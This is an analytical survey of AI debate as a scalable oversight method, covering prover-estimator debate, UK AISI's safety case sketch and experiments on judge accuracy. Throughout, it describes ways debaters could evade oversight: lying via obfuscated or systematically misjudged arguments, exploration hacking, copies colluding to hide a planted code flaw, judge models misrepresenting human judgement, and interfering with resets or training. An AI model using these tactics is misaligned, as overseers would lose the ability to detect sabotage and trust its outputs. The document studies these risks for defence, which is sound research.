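Suppose all 1,024 statements in A's argument are true. B can pretend that one is false and give the same estimates as before. A says that each estimate is too low, the judge finds that the last statement is true, and A gains 1/1,024. A liar using an argument of the same form would earn nothing on average. This difference in reward is too small to be of much use in training, so the debate in effect accepts neither argument.

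Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this drawback. They say the protocol can fail to judge some questions correctly even when both debaters know the answer, because A may know only an unstable argument for it. A long mathematical proof is the clearest example. Both debaters might be able to check every line, but one wrong line would invalidate the proof. But A needs to find only one stable argument, and the same claim may have several. Adding up a million entries is an unstable way to establish the ledger's total, while comparing the total with four separate records is a stable one. A programmer who can't prove that every line is right may still be able to supply many tests. Training would then reward A for writing programs that others can test, which would be useful in itself.

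Barnes praised the theorem but doubted that it changed much about the original problem. In her comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, she pointed out that a judge could always avoid obfuscated arguments by ignoring every argument that might be one, and that the challenge was to do this without losing good arguments. She wanted a protocol that could recognise when the debaters understand an argument well enough that they would find any mistake in it. This would let the judge trust the proof about prime numbers, which is long and unstable but which a competent debater can check. Irving agreed, and the post says it remains unclear whether most questions have stable arguments in practice.

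Barnes's criticism is fair, but the protocol still makes progress. To ignore suspicious arguments, a judge must first recognise them, whereas in this protocol A's inability to correct B's estimates identifies them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also suggest recovering some of the lost proofs by having debaters write mathematical arguments in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and use prover-estimator debate for claims that depend on uncertain evidence. Neither method would handle long arguments that are fragile and also depend on human judgement.

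### Who gains when there is no answer

A debater that expects to lose would rather have no verdict. Suppose a win scores 1 point, a loss scores -1 and an undecided debate scores 0. A liar with a 20% chance of winning expects to lose 0.6 points, so it gains 0.6 by making the debate inconclusive. Barnes and colleagues warned in 2019 that a dishonest debater might force a draw with a long or confusing argument. Obfuscation would then still help the liar, though less than when the judge accepts whatever B can't refute.

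Designers can remove A's incentive to be obscure by treating an undecided debate as a loss for A, since A made the claim. But this gives B a reason to create confusion. B can object that a true argument must be wrong somewhere, which takes no effort and which the judge can't disprove. Prover-estimator debate protects A from this when the argument is stable, by making B put numbers on its doubts. B then can't deny the conclusion without giving at least one subclaim a badly wrong estimate, and A can take that subclaim to the judge. If the argument is unstable, B can still deliberately cause a non-answer.

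A might also want the debate to end undecided. Suppose the question is whether a program that A wrote contains a security flaw, and A would prefer that nobody found out. A could offer an unstable argument even though it knows a stable one. This would mean giving up the honest reward, so A might do it only if it cared about something besides reward in the debate, such as what happened to its program. The judge would see only an argument that failed, and would have to take it on trust that A had no better one.

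Whether this works depends on what people do when a debate ends undecided. Ancient critics asked how a Pyrrhonist could act, and Sextus answered that sceptics follow appearances and the customs of their society. A company also needs a default. Suppose it uses debate to review 1,000 software changes, ten of which contain a hidden flaw. It approves 600 sound changes, and the debates about the other 400 end undecided. If the company rejects all 400, it keeps out all ten flaws but loses 390 sound changes. If it installs them anyway because it is in a hurry, all ten flaws get through, just as they would have without any debate.

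## The view that the trust only moves to the judge and the training

The judge of the ledger debate reads only a single line, but sceptics argue that trusting the verdict still requires three much larger assumptions. People's answers must not be wrong in a consistent direction, training must have produced the skilful play that the theorems describe, and the debaters must not cooperate against the judge. If any of these fails, the verdict can be wrong even if the last line was easy to read.

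The fullest list of such assumptions comes from people who want debate to work. It appears in a 2025 safety case sketch from UK AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, written by Marie Davidsen Buhl, Jacob Pfau, Benjamin Hilton and Geoffrey Irving, a co-author of the original debate paper. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular use. The sketch outlines a case that a developer might make one day and marks where the evidence is still missing.

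### Four claims a developer would have to defend

The sketch concerns an AI system that does AI research for the company that built it. The company fears that the system will sabotage the research, for instance by faking results. Developers train the system by debate before they use it and continue the training during use. They send a question to an offline data centre, where the system works for perhaps twelve hours and does what would take people one or two weeks. The system sends back a research paper, and the developers reset the data centre.

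To show that this arrangement is safe, the developers would have to defend four claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to a global equilibrium, where neither could gain much by switching to any other strategy.
2. In every such equilibrium, the system gives wrong answers to at most a small share of questions.
3. That share stays small while the system is in use.
4. The system can't do unacceptable harm with so few wrong answers.

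A judge can't check any of these by reading a debate. UK AISI doesn't think anyone could make a strong case for all four today.

### When the full procedure would be wrong too

Developers can't support the second claim by marking the system's answers to questions beyond human ability, because there is no answer key. UK AISI imagines a procedure that would be far too large to run. The procedure would cover every possible argument and counterargument, and a human judge, or a model that imitates one, would assess every final claim. The second claim then requires that debate give nearly the same answers as this procedure, and that those answers be mostly true.

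The first part depends on avoiding obfuscated arguments, and UK AISI hopes prover-estimator debate will do this. The second part would be in doubt even if a company could afford to run the whole procedure.

Experts know some things they can't prove to a judge step by step, a problem familiar from obfuscated arguments. UK AISI expects this to matter in AI research, where a lot depends on taste. A debater in this position would do better to defend an answer it can support than the one it believes, so training could teach it to ignore some of its best knowledge.

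UK AISI worries more about the reverse case, in which a false claim has a convincing deductive argument behind it. A debater can produce one by changing the meaning of a word between subclaims. Suppose A wants to show that every part of a program gives correct results:

- The first subclaim is that A has tested every part. Here "tested" means that the part ran without crashing.
- The second subclaim is that tested parts give correct results. Here "tested" means that somebody compared the part's results with known answers.

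A judge who sees only one of these subclaims, with its own definition, can correctly approve it even though the conclusion is false. Checking more final claims doesn't help, because each is true as defined.

This is the trick with the iceberg from OpenAI's physics debates, where cross-examination largely stopped it. Prover-estimator debate has a different protection in place of cross-examination. UK AISI hopes a future design can combine the two protections.

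### Mistakes that repetition does not remove

The procedure also relies on people to decide the final claims correctly. If they get 1% of these claims wrong, the amount of harm depends on whether the mistakes are random.

If the judge's mistakes are random slips, each person who judges a final claim has a 1% chance of getting it wrong, whatever the claim is. A majority vote of three people would be wrong about 0.03% of the time, and a majority vote of five about 0.001%. Training hardly needs a majority vote, because an honest debater with a good case still wins 99% of the time with a single judge.

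Suppose the ledger shows refunds in brackets, as accountants often do, so that (4,500) means minus £4,500. Refunds make up 1% of the entries, and people misread every one as a payment, so asking more people doesn't help. If a computer chose the final entry at random, the judge would still be right 99% of the time, but in a debate the debaters choose it. A can count one £4,500 refund as a payment, which makes its total £9,000 too high. B correctly follows the false subtotals down to that entry. The judge looks it up, reads it as a payment of £4,500 and rules for A. A wins whenever it lies in this way, so training will teach it to lie about refunds.

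A dishonest B can use the same mistake against a true total. B can lead the judge to any entry in the ledger by choosing which half to dispute. It picks a refund, A truthfully says the entry is minus £4,500, and the judge rules against A. One such entry is enough, so a judge who reads 999,999 out of a million entries correctly could still reject every true total.

An honest debater can easily correct this mistake by explaining what the brackets mean. The dangerous errors are the ones people still make after hearing the best explanation. UK AISI restricts its sketch to AI research partly because it expects moral and emotional bias to matter less there, but it still expects cognitive biases and faulty reasoning.

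Developers could hold trial debates in mathematics, where they know the answers, to estimate how often people make systematic errors. The results might not carry over to subjects without known answers, and judges may have biases that nobody has noticed. UK AISI adds that it is hard to know what level of systematic error is low enough. In the ledger debate, even one misjudged entry is too many, because B can steer the debate towards it and the whole verdict then depends on it.

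UK AISI suggests that designers could let debaters block certain kinds of claim that people are likely to get systematically wrong. An honest debater could then refuse to let the debate end on a bracketed entry. But a liar could also block the one entry that would expose its lie. Blocking works better when the evidence is spread out. If A's false total conflicts with ten separate records and A may block only one, B can still point to any of the other nine. Prover-estimator debate needs the same stability, and UK AISI does not yet know how to show that the questions developers care about have it.

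Other designs give the debaters less control over the debate. In the protocol that Li and colleagues propose, B picks subclaims at random, so it can't aim for a refund. But A still decides how to divide its claim, and can look for a division that hides the error where people won't see it. If A can think of 100 ways to argue for a false answer, and each has an independent 1% chance of resting on something that people misjudge, there is a 63% chance that at least one will work.

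The sketch also replaces human judges with a model that imitates them, which adds a second source of systematic error. The model may misjudge claims that people would get right, and debaters can learn to steer towards those claims too. UK AISI is most concerned that the judge model might misrepresent human judgement on purpose, perhaps in collusion with the system in training. Developers could try to show that the judge model isn't capable of such deception, but this will get harder as judge models improve.

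### What training finds

Even with a perfect judge, the theorems apply only to debaters who play about as well as possible. Training produces debaters that have stopped improving, but they can stop before they play that well.

UK AISI divides the first claim into three parts. The first is that good enough players exist that don't need unrealistic computing power, which a mathematical proof could establish. The second is that training has converged, which developers can see when further training hardly changes the rewards. The third, that the debaters have found nearly the best strategies overall, is the hardest to support.

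Suppose B checks A's arithmetic thoroughly but never asks to see an invoice, and A has learned to keep its sums right and invent invoices. B could win by examining the invoices, but a clumsy examination leads to false accusations, which lose debates. Small steps toward examining invoices make B worse at first, so training doesn't lead B to do this. The rewards level off, and A goes on inventing invoices. This is a local equilibrium, in which neither debater can gain by changing its strategy slightly, though B could gain a lot by changing it completely.

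UK AISI cites some evidence that training can find the best strategies in a reasonable time. Computers can efficiently solve games in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds, when a table can list all the possibilities. UK AISI rightly calls this evidence weak, since no table could list every possible 150-word critique. Training might also take very long because a debater has to turn what it knows from experience into explicit arguments, some of which may be enormous. UK AISI says it has no good evidence that training won't get stuck.

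#### Strategies that a debater never tries

UK AISI's main worry about training is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying a strategy that would earn a high reward, so that training won't reinforce it. For example, B might withhold a good counterargument to keep people from hearing it.

Training can only strengthen what a model sometimes does. Suppose B raises a winning objection in one debate in 1,000, and each round of training makes it 10% more common. After about 65 rounds, B will raise it in roughly half of all debates. But if B never raises it, even 65,000 rounds will change nothing, and the reward curve will look as flat as if there were no winning objection to raise.

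A developer therefore needs what UK AISI calls an exploration guarantee, which is evidence that the debaters aren't passing up large rewards from strategies they haven't tried. UK AISI doesn't know how to get one and calls this a major gap. It suggests several lines of research. One is to sample many answers from a model that developers already trust and pick the best, which would give a minimum for how much a debater should be able to discover. Another is to look inside the debater for signs that some further training data would change its reward a lot.

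A third idea is to freeze A and train B further against it. If A's reward didn't fall much, UK AISI would count that as evidence that A wasn't exploration hacking. But a steady reward mainly suggests that B had no better reply to what A was already doing. A could still be holding back a stronger argument, so developers would also need to freeze B and train A. Both tests fail if the model under further training still refuses to try certain things.

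UK AISI admits that its focus on exploration hacking is "mostly a hunch" and other failures are possible. A very capable model might manipulate the training process. UK AISI excludes this case from its sketch by assuming that the system is not extremely superhuman.

Irving considers the follow-up experiments on supervising AI systems, with or without debate, too underpowered to detect obfuscated arguments. If no such arguments appear in an experiment, that is therefore only weak evidence that trained debaters won't use them. He wants more debates with human participants, and datasets designed to test for the problem.

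### Debaters that cooperate against the judge

In a zero-sum debate, the two debaters can't both earn more by agreeing on a lie. If they did agree on one, either could win by exposing it. So collusion isn't an equilibrium, and it shouldn't last between debaters that care only about reward and play optimally. This is a good argument for zero-sum rewards, but it assumes the first claim.

Debaters could still collude if they had a goal other than winning. When one model plays both sides, its combined reward is the same whoever wins. The two copies also have the same information and can predict each other well, so they could coordinate without communicating. Suppose they are debating whether a program is safe to install, and an earlier copy of the same model wrote it and hid a flaw in it. Each debater might independently choose not to mention the flaw. They could still argue fiercely about everything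 else, so the debate would look hard-fought to the judge.

The judge's best protection against collusion is training that sometimes makes B raise the objection it has been withholding. B would then win, and training would reinforce the objection until B stopped withholding it. But nobody can yet guarantee that B will explore enough during training to try the objection. Developers could make an unspoken agreement less likely by using models from different companies, though one might then be much stronger than the other, and models trained on similar data may still share preferences.

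UK AISI notes a similar danger between separate runs of its research system. Developers reset the data centre so that one run can't build on another's sabotage. But the system might interfere with the reset, or the runs might coordinate without communicating, because the same model makes the decisions in each run.

### How many errors a company can tolerate

The last two claims in UK AISI's sketch make up for some of these weaknesses. One is that the system is used where a few errors do little damage, so debate doesn't have to eliminate them. The other is that continued training stops the error rate from rising as the system encounters new kinds of question.

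Suppose the system takes 1,000 actions in a run, each has a 1% chance of being bad, and sabotaging a research paper would take at least 30 bad actions. The expected number of bad actions is ten. If the errors are independent, the chance of 30 or more is below one in a million.

But a schemer's errors wouldn't be independent. An average error rate of 1% over 100 runs could mean 99 perfect runs and one in which every action is bad. UK AISI cautiously assumes that each remaining error does as much harm as possible, and that the system may coordinate its errors. Its argument therefore requires a limit on the errors in each run, which a low average alone doesn't provide.

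Continued training doesn't correct errors that the reward misses, and in the long run these account for most of the possible loss. With a perfect reward, the total loss compared with an aligned system grows at most in proportion to the product of the greatest damage from one decision, the delay before retraining, and the square root of the number of decisions. Four times as many decisions would therefore only double this limit. If the reward misses some errors, UK AISI adds a second term to the limit, which grows in direct proportion to the number of decisions. With a 1% error rate and retraining after every decision, and ignoring constant factors, the two terms are equal after 10,000 decisions, and the second is ten times the first after a million.

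As an extra check on the finished research paper, UK AISI proposes that a version of the model that developers have trained as a checker debate the paper several times. The company would use the paper only if it passed every time. This reduces the risk that a false paper passes by chance. Suppose a false paper has a 10% chance of fooling the judge in each debate, independently. It would pass five debates once in 100,000 attempts. But the extra debates don't help if the paper exploits a mistake that the judge always makes, because it will pass all five. They would also reject some sound papers, since one with a 95% chance of passing each debate would pass all five only 77% of the time.

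In many uses of AI, no serious error is acceptable. If a single bad action could cause a catastrophe, retraining afterwards would be too late, and UK AISI accepts that the third and fourth claims would both fail.

### Capable debaters and well-meaning ones

Supporters of debate can grant all this and still deny that the trust has only moved. They reply that the theorems assume the models are capable, not that they are well-meaning. Doubly-efficient debate protects an honest debater from an unscrupulous opponent with unlimited computing power. Prover-estimator debate requires A to know the answers to its own subclaims, but A can be entirely selfish.

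Irving explains why the theory has to state what A knows as a separate requirement. Mathematicians can rewrite a problem in an algebraic form, called a multilinear extension, for which a lot of independent evidence always exists. In principle this would make any argument stable, but the evidence is useless in a debate if A can't work it out.

UK AISI makes a similar reply about training. Nobody has a precise definition of scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims. But if developers mostly trust the reward, they only need to show that the model isn't giving up much of it, which is a clearer question. The answer would apply to all of the model's debates, whereas a judge who checks an invoice learns only about that invoice. A mistake about training would also affect every debate.

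This reply is persuasive against the charge that debate assumes honest machines, but it doesn't remove the need to know that the model is trying to win. Exploration guarantees are supposed to rule out a capable model that sometimes prefers to lose.

The theorems also often show that honesty is a winning strategy, but not that it is the only one. Suppose A gives the true total of the ledger and adds, falsely, that the finance director has approved it. The verdict doesn't depend on the approval, so B gains nothing by disputing it, and A earns the same reward with or without the lie. The reward therefore doesn't train A to stop lying. In its sketch, UK AISI asks for a game in which no dishonest answer earns a higher reward than an honest one, and a game that allows this lie could still meet that condition. The second of the sketch's four claims is stronger, because it covers every strategy that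 is close to the best.

In prover-estimator debate, a dishonest A earns less than an honest A can guarantee, but the gap can be tiny. When an honest A can guarantee a reward of 1/4,096, an A that answers only 70% of questions correctly may fall short of that by less than a ten-thousandth of a point. If developers stopped training once neither debater could gain more than a thousandth of a point, they couldn't tell from the theorem which kind of A they had.

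People disagree widely about how optimistic to be about closing such gaps. In August 2026, at a conference called ILIAD III, Irving debated the supervision of highly capable AI systems with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for his pessimism about AI. Irving had by then left UK AISI and become chief scientist at a new organisation, Resolution. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) records that the two began by taking turns to state beliefs that the other might reject, and raised or lowered a hand to show how strongly they disagreed. Yudkowsky expected superalignment, the task of aligning AI systems far more capable than people, to be "kind of beyond the reach of current human institutions or their close neighbors", and Irving signalled strong disagreement.

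Yudkowsky's claim is about institutions, so a better theorem about debate wouldn't settle it. The safety case also depends on an institution, because the company has to evaluate every answer, retrain on schedule and reset the data centre after each run, even when it is in a hurry. UK AISI suggests that developers commit to regular outside checks that they are following the procedure. It says they may also need evidence that the AI system won't switch off its own training.

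## How reliable judges are when a debate ends

UK AISI's safety case works only if judges decide the final claims correctly. Researchers have mostly measured how often judges get whole debates right instead. In a typical experiment, the judge reads a free-form exchange of at most about a thousand words and picks one of two answers, so a judge who guesses is right half the time. The debaters don't narrow the argument down to a single ledger entry, so a wrong verdict may come from the judge's last decision or from something a debater left out earlier.

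### Quotations the judge can trust

Many early experiments used QuALITY, a collection of hard multiple-choice questions about long texts. Only the debaters have the text, so they play the experts and the judge plays the layperson. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) and a two-turn sequel, people wrote the arguments. Neither version significantly improved the judges' accuracy.

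Michael and colleagues had more success with practised debaters and longer debates. Their 19 participants included 12 members of New York University's debate team. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates, compared with 74% of 96 consultancies. Some of the questions were faulty, so the researchers estimated that even a perfect judge would have scored about 92.5%. The judges saw, on average, 3.5% of the story. Consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time.

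The certified quotations in these debates are a useful but limited kind of accepted fact. If a debater quotes a character who says "I never touched the money", the judge knows that the character says it, but not whether the character is lying or whether the next paragraph contradicts the claim.

The debaters also have to find the right quotations. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, not a significant difference. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much new text per round as people did, and 35% of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations.

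Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got better results from AI debaters on the same kind of question. Debate raised the accuracy of AI judges from 48% to 76%, and that of human judges from 60% to 88%. But Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, point out that judges in that study did even better when they saw the verified quotations without the arguments. Extra rounds of debate didn't help. The judges seem to have benefited mainly from a few reliable facts, and much less from hearing the debaters answer each other.

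Kenton and colleagues tested this arrangement on three sets of questions with hidden texts, using Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro for both debaters. Most judges did better with debate than with consultancy or with no help, but Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did no better with debate than when it answered without the text. Every judge did best when it read the text itself. Developers would therefore need debate over a hidden text only when there is too much to read. They might also lack a tool for certifying facts, since most difficult questions don't have one document that contains the answer.

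### When nothing is hidden from the judge

The same study included five tasks, on school mathematics, formal logic, graduate-level science, general academic knowledge and common misconceptions. In these tasks the judge had the same information as the debaters, so they could differ only in ability. Debate again beat consultancy, but consultancy is a weak baseline because half of the consultants argue for a wrong answer. Compared with answering alone, judging a debate made GPT-3.5 a little more accurate, made no clear difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro, and made Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro less accurate. Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging copies of itself.

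Judges were no more accurate after three rounds than after one. Asking them to write out their reasoning before deciding either made no difference or lowered their accuracy, perhaps because they relied on their own weaker reasoning and ignored the debaters' better arguments. Judges also often favoured an answer because of its position, whether first or second, and did so more in debates than in the other formats. This error is systematic, but designers can cancel much of its effect by randomising the order.

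Debate did have one clear advantage, which was that it helped judges catch wrong answers. In some comparisons, the AI system defended the answer it would have given anyway, which was right 84% of the time on these five tasks. Judges who heard only that system tended to agree with it even when it was wrong. When an opponent argued for the other answer, judges rejected many more of the wrong answers and slightly more of the right ones. This is probably a good tradeoff for training, because approving a wrong answer teaches the system to repeat it.

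These judges were models from 2023 and 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to current systems. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tests newer ones. A proposer writes a solution and argues for it, a critic says whether it agrees and why, and a weaker judge decides whether the solution is correct. Neither debater has to defend an answer it considers wrong. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, which require working out a rule from a few example grids and applying it to a new grid.

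The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right answers and recognising wrong ones, so a judge that approved everything would score badly. They compared debate with a form of consultancy in which the proposer argues for its own solution and nobody criticises it. They also read samples of the verdicts to see whether the judge had worked through the solution or only summarised what the participants said.

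| Debaters and judge | Task | Gain from debate (points) | Judge checked, without a critic | Judge checked, with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
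| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

The percentages cover only correct verdicts. The first gain is also less certain than it looks, because it fell to 7.3 points when the researchers gave the judge simpler instructions.

Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. Neither condition held in the two pairings where debate failed. The most striking case is the judge gpt-oss-20B, which checked the solution behind 82% of its correct verdicts when it heard only the proposer, but 31% when it also heard a critic. It treated the critic's opinion as testimony and apparently checked less because a critic was present, although a critic is supposed to give the judge something to check.

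Checking a critic's claim can be much easier than solving the problem. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only 12.5% of the puzzles by itself. But if a critic says that the proposed rule gives the wrong colour in the second example, the judge only has to check that example. In the three successful pairings, debate cut the rate at which judges approved wrong solutions by 7.3 to 10 points.

However, the judges didn't become better than their critics. In the successful pairings, their scores ended up within three points of the critic's own. Nearly all the gain came from the critic's first statement, and verdicts with and without the later rebuttals agreed in 94% to 99% of cases. The study covered only five pairings, which is too few to show which of the two conditions matters more, and only tasks with answers that a computer could mark.

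### Experts that are allowed to change their minds

If the judge's verdict adds little, another option is to have the experts settle the matter themselves. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, tested a method based on human mediation. It works as follows:

1. Two AI experts answer a question independently and give their reasons.
2. Each reads the other's argument and looks for the crux, which is the premise, inference or smaller question that accounts for their disagreement.
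3. Each says how confident it now is, and either keeps its answer or adopts the other's.
4. They repeat this until they agree, or until five turns have passed.
5. A weaker judge reads the exchange and gives the final answer.

Two accountants might disagree about the total of a ledger because one reads a figure in brackets as a payment and the other reads it as a refund. In principle, the judge could then check that one point and ignore everything else.

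Jiang and colleagues tested judges on 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which two experts had disagreed and exactly one was right. The pairs of experts were GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking. The judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, were right only 19.6% of the time without help. They averaged 49.2% after ordinary debates and 62.1% after the experts tried to resolve their disagreement. Judges did better with attempts at resolution than with ordinary debates in 10 of 12 combinations of experts, judge and question set, and the difference was statistically significant in eight of them.

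The judge seems to have had little to do with this success. The experts reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and the judge, GPT-4o-mini, then adopted their shared answer 605 times out of 607, so it was not deciding a crux. When it was wrong, it was nearly always because the expert with the right answer had abandoned it, which Jiang and colleagues call an "agreement trap".

The gain also looks smaller in other comparisons. Since one of the two experts was always right, a judge who tossed a coin between them would have scored 50%, slightly more than judges scored after a debate. A judge who always followed the stronger expert in each pair would have scored 64.6%, slightly more than judges scored with the new method. When the experts were GPT-4o and Claude, judges did better after reading separate arguments, without replies (59.3%), than when the experts worked out their differences (56.5%).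 With the other pair, judges did much better when the experts worked out their differences (67.6% against 54.6%).

The method replaces trust in the judge with trust in the experts. Jiang and colleagues assume that the experts follow instructions and reason reliably, and say that dishonest experts would be a problem for both methods. The problem would probably be worse for theirs, because two copies of a model that preferred the same false answer could agree on it immediately, and this judge would accept it. In a zero-sum debate, at least one of them would have an incentive to object.

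### What the judge believed before the debate

Judges in the short-story experiments started with no opinion because they had never heard of the stories, but people already have beliefs about most questions that matter. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports a study of 507 people recruited online and divided among five conditions. Each person judged one topic from a list of ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about.

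One topic was supersonic passenger aircraft. Somebody who thinks no such aircraft ever flew will probably also think that American policy in the 1970s was about exploratory research, when it actually restricted an existing market. About half of the participants in each condition began with the false general belief, and the rest began with the true one. They chose between two statements, said how confident they were, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words.

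Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Consultancy lowered it from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change well within the range of chance. The researchers also asked some people a related question that the debate hadn't covered, such as whether a supersonic aircraft that crashed in 2000 was on a commercial flight. After the debate, 58.4% of these people answered correctly. What they had learned may have carried over, but this figure is not significantly better than guessing.

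The main result, a rise from 38 to 53 correct answers out of 92, is encouraging but fragile. If all 92 people had answered by tossing a coin, they would have got at least 53 right about 9% of the time. The group also started unusually low, as the other four conditions began between 50% and 52%. If some of the early answers were unlucky guesses, asking again would have brought the group closer to 50% without any debate. The experiment is fair evidence that debate moves people towards the truth, but it doesn't show that they are reliable judges afterwards.

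#### Whether confidence is a good guide

A debate could end undecided whenever the judge isn't confident enough. In the same study, 61.3% of people who had read a debate, including those who later discussed it in groups, were right. Only 27.6% said they were at least 85% confident, and 75% of those were right. Requiring that much confidence would leave nearly three-quarters of the questions undecided, and a quarter of the rest would still be decided wrongly. The judges whom Michael and colleagues trained and ranked on a leaderboard did better, but they were also overconfident. When they were at least 95% sure, they were right 88% of the time.

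Combining several judges helped somewhat. When the researchers grouped people's answers and weighted each vote by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate with one another did not help, as 63.0% were right before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

#### AI judges with beliefs of their own

AI judges usually knew the answers to these questions already, so they had less to gain. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though this could be chance. Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to about the level of random guessing (47.5%) after reading arguments for both sides.

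The researchers also instructed some AI judges to hold a true or false general belief, to imitate people's prior opinions. With a false belief, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13.1% before the debate to 8.1% after it, and GPT-5.2's fell from 16.7% to 5.6%. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved the most, from 3.5% to 20.2%, but was still wrong about four times out of five. Some of these judges evidently used the debate to find support for the belief they had been given.

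This is weaker evidence about real beliefs than it may appear. The researchers told each judge to answer from its assigned point of view but to change its mind if the debate gave it strong enough reasons, so a judge that kept its false belief may have been playing its assigned role. The researchers acknowledge this, and also that no outside experts verified the statements they wrote.

Larger panels of AI judges did no better than small ones. On panels made up only of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority tended to switch to the majority's answer, whether or not it was right. In panels of three, a lone judge with the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while a lone judge with the wrong answer corrected it only 17.7% of the time. But discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge panels that mixed models and personas from 58.3% to 64.3%.

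### When the judge can check a few facts

In a small 2026 experiment, a judge who could check some of the debaters' claims did worse than one who could check none. The experimenter used an AI model to write descriptions of three fictional continents, each about a page long, and 106 questions about them, such as whether a blockade had strengthened or weakened a country's economy. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta, debated each question three times, one defending the right answer and the other a wrong one.

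The debaters could read the descriptions, but the judge couldn't. The judge could submit a limited number of claims to a fact-checker, another copy of the same model that had the description and answered "yes", "no" or "not addressed". One judge was as large as the debaters and the other was much smaller. The table shows how often the dishonest debater won.

| Checks allowed | Larger judge (70B) | Smaller judge (8B) |
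|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | not tested |

The experimenter read the debates that a judge had got right without checks but wrong with them, and found two main causes. The first was errors by the fact-checker, which accounted for about 60% of these reversals with the larger judge. In one case, the judge asked whether the text said that a government had paid a penalty in iron without dispute. The text said that the government had paid but mentioned no dispute. The fact-checker answered "no" when it should have answered "not addressed", which undermined the honest debater's case.

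The second cause, which accounted for about 80% of the reversals with the smaller judge, was that the judge checked a claim by the dishonest debater that was true but irrelevant to the question. When the fact-checker confirmed the claim, the judge trusted the rest of that debater's case too. For example, a debater could say correctly that a country had lost its supply of tin, but that wouldn't show that the country ended up poorer, because it might have learned to make iron.

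In the ledger debate, B tells the judge which line to read, and that line decides the dispute. The judges in this experiment had to choose for themselves what to check. They might have done better if each debater had picked one of its opponent's claims for checking, but the experiment didn't test this.

These results are tentative. Each figure up to five checks comes from 318 debates, but those use three versions of each of 106 questions, so a few badly written questions could have a large effect. The result for twenty checks comes from only 39 debates. If the dishonest debater's true chance of winning were 7%, it would still lose all 39 about 6% of the time. Both models are also small by current standards.

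The 1.9% error rate is oddly low for a judge that had never seen the descriptions and couldn't check anything. The two-worlds argument implies that such a judge can do no better than guess when both debaters play as well as possible, so these debaters didn't. Probably the liar was unconvincing, or the right answers sounded more specific. Against a better liar, the judge would have made more errors for checks to correct, and a few checks might have done more good than harm.

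### As the debaters pull further ahead

Developers want to use debate on systems much more capable than the judge, so it matters how the judge's accuracy changes as the gap widens. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied four games in which weaker models supervise stronger ones: debate, a simulated war game, a search for malicious code, and Mafia, a party game about spotting liars. They measured ability in Elo points, which are also used to rate chess players. A chess player rated 400 points above an opponent can expect to score about 91% of the available points.

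At that gap, they estimated that supervision would succeed 51.7% of the time with debate and between 9.4% and 13.5% of the time in the other three games. These rates fell further as the supervised system grew stronger. The estimates come from simple games, and a real debate might go better or worse.

Other results suggest that stronger debaters don't always make the judge's task harder. When Kenton and colleagues kept the judge the same but replaced both the honest and the dishonest debater with stronger ones, the judge became slightly more accurate, most clearly on questions with hidden texts. Michael and colleagues found something similar: when skilled people argued instead of GPT-4, accuracy rose from 78% to 84% in debates but fell from 80% to 74% in consultancies. Accuracy fell in consultancies because people were much better than GPT-4 at defending a wrong answer and had no opponent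 to challenge them.

The debaters in these experiments were close enough to the judge's level for the judge to follow them. The judges who gained least were usually the weakest models or models as capable as the debaters, which suggests that debate works best with a moderate gap in capability between judge and debaters. People don't fit this pattern neatly, since they gained from debates between copies of Claude Opus 4.5 while small models lost. No experiment has yet tested people on arguments far beyond them.

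### Which accepted premises fail most often

Kenton and colleagues looked for the reasons judges go wrong by reading 24 debates in which their strongest judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, chose the wrong answer. Half came from PrOntoQA, a logic task about what follows from a list of statements such as "Fae is a cat". In these, one debater defended the correct chain of reasoning, and the other defended a copy in which some statements were replaced with their opposites. The other half came from TruthfulQA, a set of questions on topics about which people often repeat falsehoods.

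| Main cause of the wrong verdict | Logic task | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| The judge reasoned badly | 11 | 1 |
| The question was ambiguous, and the dishonest debater chose a reading that suited its answer | 0 | 6 |
| The dishonest debater drew the judge's attention to only part of the question | 0 | 2 |
| The honest debater argued badly | 1 | 2 |
| The judge needed a fact from outside the debate | 0 | 1 |

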